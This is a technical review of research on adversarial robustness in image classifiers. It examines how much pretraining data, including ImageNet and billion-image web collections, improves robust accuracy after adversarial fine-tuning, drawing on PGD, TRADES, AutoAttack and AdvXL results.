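# Does pretraining on more data make vision models more robust after adversarial fine-tuning?

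## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and where pretraining data enter

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large general collection of images (pretraining) and train it further on the smaller collection they care about (fine-tuning). Pretraining on a larger collection tends to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether it also improves accuracy on images altered to make the classifier fail.

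### Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

A network can classify an image correctly but misclassify a copy altered so slightly that few people would notice. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, an adversarial example is an image z that the classifier assigns to a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

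The limit ε is called the perturbation radius. Most studies measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Digital images store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so a radius of 4/255, the usual choice for ImageNet, allows a shift of up to four levels. The usual choice for smaller images is 8/255, which allows a shift of up to eight.

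Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the radius. The two can differ greatly. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports a normally trained network with 96.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

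A classifier with two inputs shows how this happens. Let its score be 2x₁ − x₂, with weights (2, −1), and let a positive score mean class A. The point (0.4, 0.6) belongs to class A and scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This score is the point's margin, or how far the score can fall before the classification changes. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 reduces it by another 0.1. The score falls to −0.1, so the classifier gives the wrong class. No permitted change lowers the score further, because both coordinates have already moved by the full ε in the direction that reduces it. For any linear classifier, the largest possible drop in margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and only points with a margin above that amount are safe.

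Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly around a given image, so the effects of changing each input value add together. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. On handwritten digits, a standard network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

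### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training on inputs that have just been altered to raise the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

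Here θ denotes the network's weights, (x, y) an image and its label drawn from the data 𝒟, and δ the perturbation. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most. Training defends against this attack through the outer minimum, choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

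$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

The attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then brings any value more than ε from its original back within that limit. In the two-input example these directions never change, so four steps of 0.025 reach the worst corner, (0.3, 0.7), and further steps stay there. In a network the directions change as the image changes, so the number of steps matters (PGD-20 uses twenty).

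Each training update then takes a batch of images, alters them by running PGD against the current weights, and adjusts the weights on the altered batch. With the usual ten PGD steps, robust fine-tuning takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pretrained networks. The extra computation also limits which models a developer can start from. Robust pretraining is rare, and Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, observe that nearly all widely used public models were pretrained without attacks.

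A popular variant, TRADES, treats accuracy and stability as separate terms. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the fact that robust error is the sum of two things: ordinary mistakes, and correct answers that sit within ε of the decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

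KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the clean image and its altered copy. Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They recommended β = 6 for larger networks on this dataset, and the experiments in *SORA* (2026) still use that value. The second term doesn't contain the label y, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

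### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

If an attack misses an adversarial example, the image counts as safe. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. For a single CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% with a one-step attack, 50.0% with PGD-7 and 45.8% with PGD-20.

Adding steps does not always solve the problem. Croce and Hein blame two features of ordinary PGD: a fixed step size that the user has to choose, and a loss whose gradient can vanish. The gradient vanishes, for example, at the point (0.4, 0.6) if the weights (2, −1) are multiplied by 1,000. The classifier's decisions and adversarial examples stay the same, but the point now scores 200. The probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the computed gradient rounds to 0, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Something similar happened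 with one published defence in their survey, which had 79.7% robust accuracy under an attack using the standard loss and 40.2% under a broader test.

That broader test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one using the standard loss and the other using a loss that stays the same when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For thirteen models, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

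Models that use plain adversarial training lose much less accuracy under stronger attacks. The adversarially pretrained CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues went from 57.4% to 54.9%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual gap between a 40-step PGD test and AutoAttack at about one point. Results from papers that ran different attacks can therefore be compared when two such models differ by ten points, but not when they differ by only one or two. ImageNet results under AutoAttack also carry sampling error, because they usually rest on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 points on a score near 50%.

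In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, and people misclassified them too. The right ceiling for robust accuracy is therefore below 100%.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also uses AutoAttack to rank models by robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench entries with standard models. The 30 ImageNet entries average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. On average, their clean accuracy is 8.5 points lower than that of a standard network of the same or a closely related design.

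### The image collections

The studies use a handful of datasets, the largest of which is more than ten thousand times the size of the smallest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used four of them in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* and describe how each was created.

| Collection | Images | Annotation | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 60,000 each, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 or 100 classes | Target task |
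| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | 1,000 classes | Pretraining or target task |
| ImageNet-21K (also called ImageNet-22K) | about 13 million | about 19,000 classes | Pretraining |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | Web captions | Pretraining |
| DataComp-1B | about 1.3 billion | Web captions | Pretraining |
| LAION-2B | about 2 billion | Web captions | Pretraining |

The pretraining datasets in the table differ in more than size. ImageNet has curated labels, whereas the automatically filtered web collections pair each image with whatever text appeared beside it. If a network does better after pretraining on DataComp-1B than on ImageNet-1K, the cause could be the thousandfold increase in images, the kind of images, the training signal, or some combination of these.

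### Four ways of using the data

Adversarial training from random weights is the baseline. The network is trained only on the target dataset, and the attack perturbs every training image. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial fine-tuning after standard pretraining uses the same objective as adversarial training from scratch and changes only the starting weights. The developer takes a pretrained backbone (the whole network except its last layer), adds a new classification layer for the target classes, and runs adversarial training. This usually updates all the weights, but linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new layer. The pretraining images are never attacked, so they can contribute to robustness only through features that were learned on clean images and survive the later training.

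In adversarial pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning, the attack perturbs the images in the large pretraining dataset as well as those used for fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with ImageNet-1K shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned on CIFAR for five epochs (passes through the data). Wang and colleagues made the method practical at web scale by pretraining on lower-resolution images with a one-step attack and using full resolution and three-step attacks only in a short final stage.

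Another option is to skip separate pretraining and add extra images to the robust training itself. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to guess labels for 500,000 similar unlabelled images, and ran TRADES on both sets together. Robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Standard training with the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images helped robustness only when training included attacks on them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a gain of 4 points over the previous best CIFAR-10 result from a similar method. More recently, Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and reached 74% under AutoAttack.

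Adversarial pretraining is similar to adding images to the training set, since both train the model on attacked versions of the extra images. They differ in whether the extra images share the target's classes and in whether training on them happens before or alongside the target task. This difference matters for claims about the value of pretraining, because the 74% result shows that more data can help robust training but is not evidence about how to initialize the weights.

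### Three separate questions

Papers that report a benefit from pretraining often answer different questions.

Pretraining can improve robust accuracy without adding data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained six network designs on ImageNet-1K for 50 epochs, once from random weights and once from standard models already trained on ImageNet-1K. Starting from the pretrained models raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by between 4.5 and 9.9 points. Both runs used the same images, so the gain cannot come from a larger dataset. It probably comes from an easier optimisation problem, though the pretrained networks had also had more training in total.

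Testing whether more pretraining data helps requires a comparison with a network pretrained on less data, ideally one of the same design. Singh and colleagues saw no additional benefit when they switched to a stronger starting model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with ten times as many images. A paper that compared ImageNet-21K weights only with random weights would have found a large gain and could easily have credited it to the extra data.

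Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that pretraining alone does not make a model much less vulnerable, but that finding concerns models with no adversarial training afterwards. The current disagreement is about how much pretraining helps after adversarial fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues found that standard pretraining gave no substantial robustness on CIFAR, while adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 57.4%. This result is compatible with the ImageNet gains from standard pretrained weights because the fine-tuning was so different: five epochs at a low learning rate on CIFAR, and fifty epochs over more than a million images on ImageNet.

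## The first case for more data: adversarial pretraining on labelled ImageNet

In 2018 no published network had reached 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The networks had enough capacity to be robust. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On handwritten digits, the same method reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. They suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few to make a standard network robust.

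### Why robust accuracy may need more images

Their main argument uses a simple artificial dataset with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a d-dimensional point drawn from a normal distribution centred on yθ\*, where θ\* is a fixed but unknown vector. Each coordinate of θ\* has a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which can grow with d, up to a constant times d^(1/4). With that much noise, a single coordinate carries almost no information about the class, but all the coordinates combined identify it reliably.

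In this setting one labelled example is enough for an accurate classifier. Using yx as the weights of a linear classifier gives, with high probability, an error of at most 1%. A robust classifier needs many more. If an attacker can move every coordinate by ε, the required number of examples n satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

where c and c′ are constants and ε lies between a small threshold and 1/4. The upper bound comes from averaging the examples. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, the number of examples therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, while an accurate classifier still needs only one.

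The linear rule from the previous section explains the difference. Errors in its weights mostly cancel on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit each error separately, because an attack can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ\* is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. Weights copied from one example give an average margin of 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so mistakes on clean inputs are rare. But these weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values sum to about 40,700. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower every margin by about 10,200, enough to misclassify roughly half the test points. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The absolute weights then sum to about 11,700, and the attacker can lower each margin by only about 2,900.

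It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a dataset whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. There, rounding each input undoes the attack, and one example is again enough for a robust classifier. So the need for more data depends on the kind of data. Their experiments on three collections of real images were consistent with the theorem, though, because networks trained on subsets of each always needed far more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

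The theorem concerns examples of the target task, so it does not directly show that images from another collection would help. But Schmidt and colleagues noted that their lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most values of θ\*, and that an algorithm with prior information about the right θ\* could need fewer examples. Pretraining could plausibly provide such information, and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it as a substitute for the missing target images.

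### The claim that pretraining only saves time

There was also reason to doubt that pretraining would help. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained systems to locate and name objects in photographs, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They used COCO, which has about 118,000 training images, and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained system scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the gap had closed, with scores of 41.1 and 41.3 respectively.

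The result held with much less target data. On 10,000 COCO images, the scores were 26.0 with pretraining and 25.9 without. Pretraining made a large difference only on very small sets, raising the score from 9.3 to 16.0 with 3,500 images and from 3.5 to 9.9 with 1,000. He et al. concluded that ImageNet pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily improve final accuracy unless the target dataset is tiny. They advised collecting more target images instead.

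None of these experiments included an attack. If the conclusion also held for adversarial training, a developer could get the same robust accuracy without pretraining on ImageNet by training for longer.

### The 2019 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues accepted the conclusion for clean accuracy but disputed it for robust accuracy. For the adversarial pretraining on shrunken ImageNet-1K described earlier, they used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width, and about 36 million weights. They then fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas they trained from scratch for 100 epochs at an initial rate of 0.1. They used a radius of 8/255 in both cases and tested with PGD-20.

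| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Adversarial pretraining on labelled ImageNet raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, but hardly changed clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone would have supported He and colleagues' view that pretraining made no difference.

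In the first of two further runs to test what the network had carried over, Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pretrained backbone and adversarially trained only the last layer. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the networks trained entirely on CIFAR. Features learned through adversarial training on ImageNet evidently stayed robust on images from a different collection. But they were not enough for the full result, as adjusting all the weights added another 10.8 points on CIFAR-10.

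The second run tested whether the benefit came from pretraining on images of CIFAR-10's own classes, such as dogs, cats, birds and trucks, which are also common in ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from the pretraining set and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, a Wide ResNet-40-2. Robust accuracy was only 1.04 points lower than with all 1,000 classes. They concluded that simply training on more natural images increases robustness. The result is evidence against class overlap as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the amount of data matters, because the reduced set still had about 85% of the classes and the run compared only one pair of networks.

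Hendrycks and colleagues used an untargeted attack in pretraining, so any wrong class counted as a success. Other researchers working on ImageNet had used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one chosen wrong class. In a short remark that later work kept returning to, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that pretraining with a targeted attack, like pretraining with no attack, failed to give substantial robustness.

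They gave no numbers for this, and their short fine-tuning schedule gave a network pretrained on clean images little chance to become robust. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) describes ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on the same network design, with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Better starting weights did lead to higher robust accuracy there, so the 2019 remark is best read as a finding about one short schedule.

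### How much of the 11.6 points survives

A weak attack does not explain most of the pretrained CIFAR-10 network's large gain in robust accuracy. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside tester, then repeated the 100-step attack from 1,000 random starting points per image and got 52.9%, though on only 1,000 test images. Under AutoAttack, the pretrained network's accuracy was 54.9%, which is 10.9 points higher than the 44.0% Croce and Hein measured for the original network of Mądry and colleagues.

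The baseline was the weaker side of the comparison. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the training images kept improving. They named this robust overfitting. The simple fix is early stopping, where the weights are kept from the best point in training instead of the last.

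Their early-stopped network, trained without ImageNet, reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack used in the TRADES paper, 0.3 points above the ImageNet-pretrained network. On these figures, early stopping would account for the entire gain.

Rice and colleagues picked the best stopping point by looking at test images, but this matters very little. When they chose it for a smaller network using 1,000 images held out from the training set, robust accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. The choice of attack matters more, because early-stopped networks lose more accuracy than the pretrained one when the attack gets stronger. PGD-20 therefore makes the two look closer than they are.

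*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides the closest comparison under a strong attack. Its baseline is a Wide ResNet-28-10, the same design as the pretrained network, trained with early stopping on a separate validation set. Its robust accuracy averaged 50.8% over ten training runs, with a spread of 0.23 points. The test combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack, and its results on two public models were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The pretrained network is about 4.1 points ahead of this baseline. Replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES raises the baseline to 51.9% and cuts the lead to 3.0 points.

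*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives a second comparison, against a deeper network trained from scratch, Wide ResNet-34-10. That network scored 52.6% at its best point, 2.3 points below the pretrained network. The paper then trains both networks with a new technique, which shifts the weights at each update in a direction that raises the loss, so that the network learns to keep its loss low despite the shift. With this technique, the pretrained network rose to 57.4% and the one trained from scratch to 54.0%, a gap of 3.4 points.

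| Network trained on CIFAR-10 alone | Its robust accuracy | ImageNet-pretrained network | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network of Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% | 54.9% | 10.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, early stopping | 50.8% | 54.9% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, early stopping and TRADES | 51.9% | 54.9% | 3.0 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, best point in training | 52.6% | 54.9% | 2.3 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20, early stopping | 53.4% | 54.9% | 1.5 |
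| Wide ResNet-34-10, weight perturbation on both sides | 54.0% | 57.4% | 3.4 |

Rice and colleagues released the 34-20 network in the table, and Croce and Hein tested it. It has about five times as many weights as the pretrained network, so comparing the two probably understates what pretraining adds at equal size. Without that network, two to four points of the original 11.6-point gain remain on CIFAR-10. The rest came from comparing a new method with a baseline that nobody yet knew how to train well.

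Pretraining also has an advantage in clean accuracy that the 2019 table doesn't show. The pretrained network reaches 87.1%, compared with 84.9% for the early-stopped Wide ResNet-28-10 and 82.7% for the TRADES version. Pretraining improves both clean and robust accuracy over baselines that are robust enough to be competitive.

Even the remaining gain is somewhat uncertain. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slightly different value of weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. That is larger than the whole remaining lead, so a well-chosen setting might narrow the lead further. But the pretrained network was also trained with an untuned recipe, and results with weight perturbation showed that it too could improve.

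Pretraining may account for more of the gain on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack the pretrained network scored 28.4%, compared with 19.0% for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, which is a much smaller ResNet-18. But on CIFAR-10 Rice and colleagues gained only about 3.5 points by moving from a ResNet-18 to a Wide ResNet, so size alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 9 points. Pretraining could also plausibly help more on CIFAR-100 because it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Comparing networks of equal size would show how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

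Robust overfitting also weakens the argument that pretraining merely saves time. Kaiming He and colleagues found that networks without pretraining could catch up if they were trained for longer. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, longer training eventually makes the network worse, and even at its best it does worse than the pretrained network under strong attacks. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only adding extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone. Their objection therefore removes most of the 2019 gain but doesn't refute the idea that robust training is short of data.

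### What the experiment left open

Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretraining on one dataset with no pretraining. They did not vary the size of the pretraining set, so their result cannot show how robust accuracy changes as the set grows. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes an early test of pretraining set size, but only with 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images. It also attributes most of the final robustness to full adversarial fine-tuning and less to robust pretraining.

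The amount of training also differed. One pass over ImageNet-1K involves about as many images as 26 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, and the pretrained network was trained on attacked versions of all the ImageNet images. Because of robust overfitting, more passes over CIFAR-10 probably would not have closed the gap. But a smaller, equally varied set might have worked as well as the full ImageNet-1K if it had been used for more passes.

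Every pretraining image had a label, so the experiment could not show how much of the benefit came from the images and how much from the labels. The remark about pretraining without attacks needed to be tested with longer fine-tuning and published numbers. All the images were also tiny. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2019 that adversarial training was not known to work even on images of 64 by 64 pixels, so it was unclear whether the method would work on photographs of ordinary size, let alone on the billion-image collections that later teams used.

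## The strongest case for scale: adversarial pretraining on up to a billion images

Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained image networks had about 200 million weights and learned from the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. In January of that year, Wang and colleagues used a method they named AdvXL to train a network with a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a web collection about a thousand times larger than ImageNet-1K. They adversarially perturbed the images throughout training. After a short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, up from the previous record of 59.6%.

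The 11.4-point gain is several times what remains of the 2019 gain on CIFAR-10, and far too large to be sampling error. But we can't easily tell how much of it comes from the extra images, because the record network was also larger than its predecessors, trained for longer, learned from captions as well as labels, and processed larger images at test time.

### How AdvXL makes a billion images affordable

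AdvXL saves most of its computation in a long first stage that uses small images and a weak attack.

Most of the networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as one unit, so smaller images take less computation. ViT-B/16, the base-sized model with patches 16 pixels wide, cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches. Shrinking the image to 112×112 reduces the number of patches to 49 and the computation to about a quarter.

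The weak attack cuts computation by a further factor of two. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with a three-step attack therefore takes four rounds of these passes per batch, compared with two for a one-step attack. With both savings, each image takes about an eighth as much computation in the first stage as in the second.

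The record run had three stages:

1. The network saw 5.12 billion images from DataComp-1B, about four passes through the collection, at only 84 pixels. The paper's tables differ on whether the attack took one step or two.
2. It then saw 38.4 million images at 224 pixels with a three-step attack, equal to 30 passes over ImageNet-1K.
3. A last stage used 6.4 million images at 336 pixels, equal to five passes.

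Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the first stage needs a different training target. AdvXL uses the one from CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced and first trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. Wang and colleagues trained only the image encoder and used a frozen text encoder from CLIPA, a way of training CLIP with less compute.

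For a batch of n images with vectors u and captions with vectors v, all of length 1, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the network picks the right caption for each image, and the second how well it picks the right image for each caption. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

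The captions in a batch take the place of the fixed classes used in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose a batch has three captions, and a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 and 0.05 with the others. With τ = 0.05, the network gives the right caption a probability of 98%. The attacker alters the photograph to raise the loss, perhaps lowering the first similarity to 0.15 and raising the second to 0.20, which reduces the probability of the right caption to 26%. Training then updates the image encoder's weights to raise that probability again.

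### What the savings cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcuts on ViT-B/16, using ImageNet-1K alone and measuring robust accuracy with PGD-20. By default, they trained for 200 passes over the dataset in the first stage and 20 in the second.

| First stage | Second stage | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, one-step attack | 224 pixels, three-step attack | 75.5% | 54.5% |
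| 112 pixels, one-step attack (default) | 224 pixels, three-step attack | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, three-step attack | 224 pixels, three-step attack | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, one-step attack | 224 pixels, one-step attack | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 pixels, one-step attack | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images cut first-stage computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random cut computation by the same amount but gave only 46.5% robust accuracy, and keeping one large block of patches gave 49.3%. Shrinking probably works better because the smaller image still shows the whole scene.

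Using a weaker attack in the first stage did not reduce robust accuracy, as long as the second stage used a strong one. Training with three attack steps in both stages gave the same robust accuracy, 52.5%, and slightly lower clean accuracy. The second stage raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points and took about 60% as much computation as the first. Using that computation to lengthen the first stage instead gave much worse results.

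These tests used a small network on a small collection, so they don't show how much the shortcuts reduced the record models' robustness. The record models were trained mostly on 84-pixel images, which yield only 36 patches when each patch is 14 pixels wide. ViT-B/16 also gets 36 patches from a 96-pixel image, and training at that size lowered its robust accuracy to 49.9%, 4.6 points below training on full-sized images. The record models might therefore have done better with larger images. But Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion images at full resolution with a strong attack would have taken about twenty times as much compute.

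### How much of the gain comes from data

Wang and colleagues also varied the model, the dataset and the length of training. Every network in the table below finished its training with the same 38.4 million images at 224 pixels. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations, and robust accuracy is again measured against PGD-20.

| Model | Collection added to ImageNet-1K | Images seen in the first stage | Compute | Clean | Robust |
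|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
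| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Robust accuracy rises by 15.2 points from the first row to the last, but only one comparison changes the data alone. It pretrains ViT-L/16 on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many distinct images, and keeps the total number of training images seen the same. Robust accuracy was 1.1 points higher with ImageNet-21K (56.1% versus 55.0%). Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so this small gain is somewhat uncertain.

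The other 14.1 points come from steps that changed something other than the data, either alone or along with it. Replacing ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1K added 2.0 points. Training ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-21K for three times as long added 2.2, and moving from there to ViT-H/14 added another 2.2, despite smaller training images. The last step, from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B with ViT-H/14, added 7.7 points, about half of the total. It kept the model and image size fixed but used a hundred times as many distinct images, made training 6.5 times as long, and replaced class labels with captions.

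The value of more data depends on how long the network trains, so data account for more than the 1.1 points measured here. Over a training run of 256 million images, a network sees each ImageNet-1K picture about 200 times but each ImageNet-21K picture only about 20 times. After 200 repetitions there is little left to learn, and Rice and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that further repetition can even reduce robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that longer training on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing gains, though they didn't publish the figures. Longer training on ImageNet-21K could still improve the network.

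The robust accuracy of ViT-L/16 after 789 million images from ImageNet-1K would separate the two effects. If it were 55.5%, longer training would add 0.5 points on the smaller collection and 2.2 on the larger one. The larger collection would add 1.1 points with short training and 2.8 with long training. Part of the gain would then require both the larger collection and longer training.

The benefit of a larger model also depends on the amount of training data. On ImageNet-1K, ViT-H/14 needed more than three times the computation of ViT-L/16 and had higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower. On ImageNet-21K, its robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher. A larger network can fit more detail, and when it trains repeatedly on the same million images, some of that detail is likely to be specific to those images. Wang and colleagues compare this with the finding in language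 modelling that model size and training data should grow together. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, modelling robustness as a function of model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic images. They concluded that earlier work had used its resources inefficiently.

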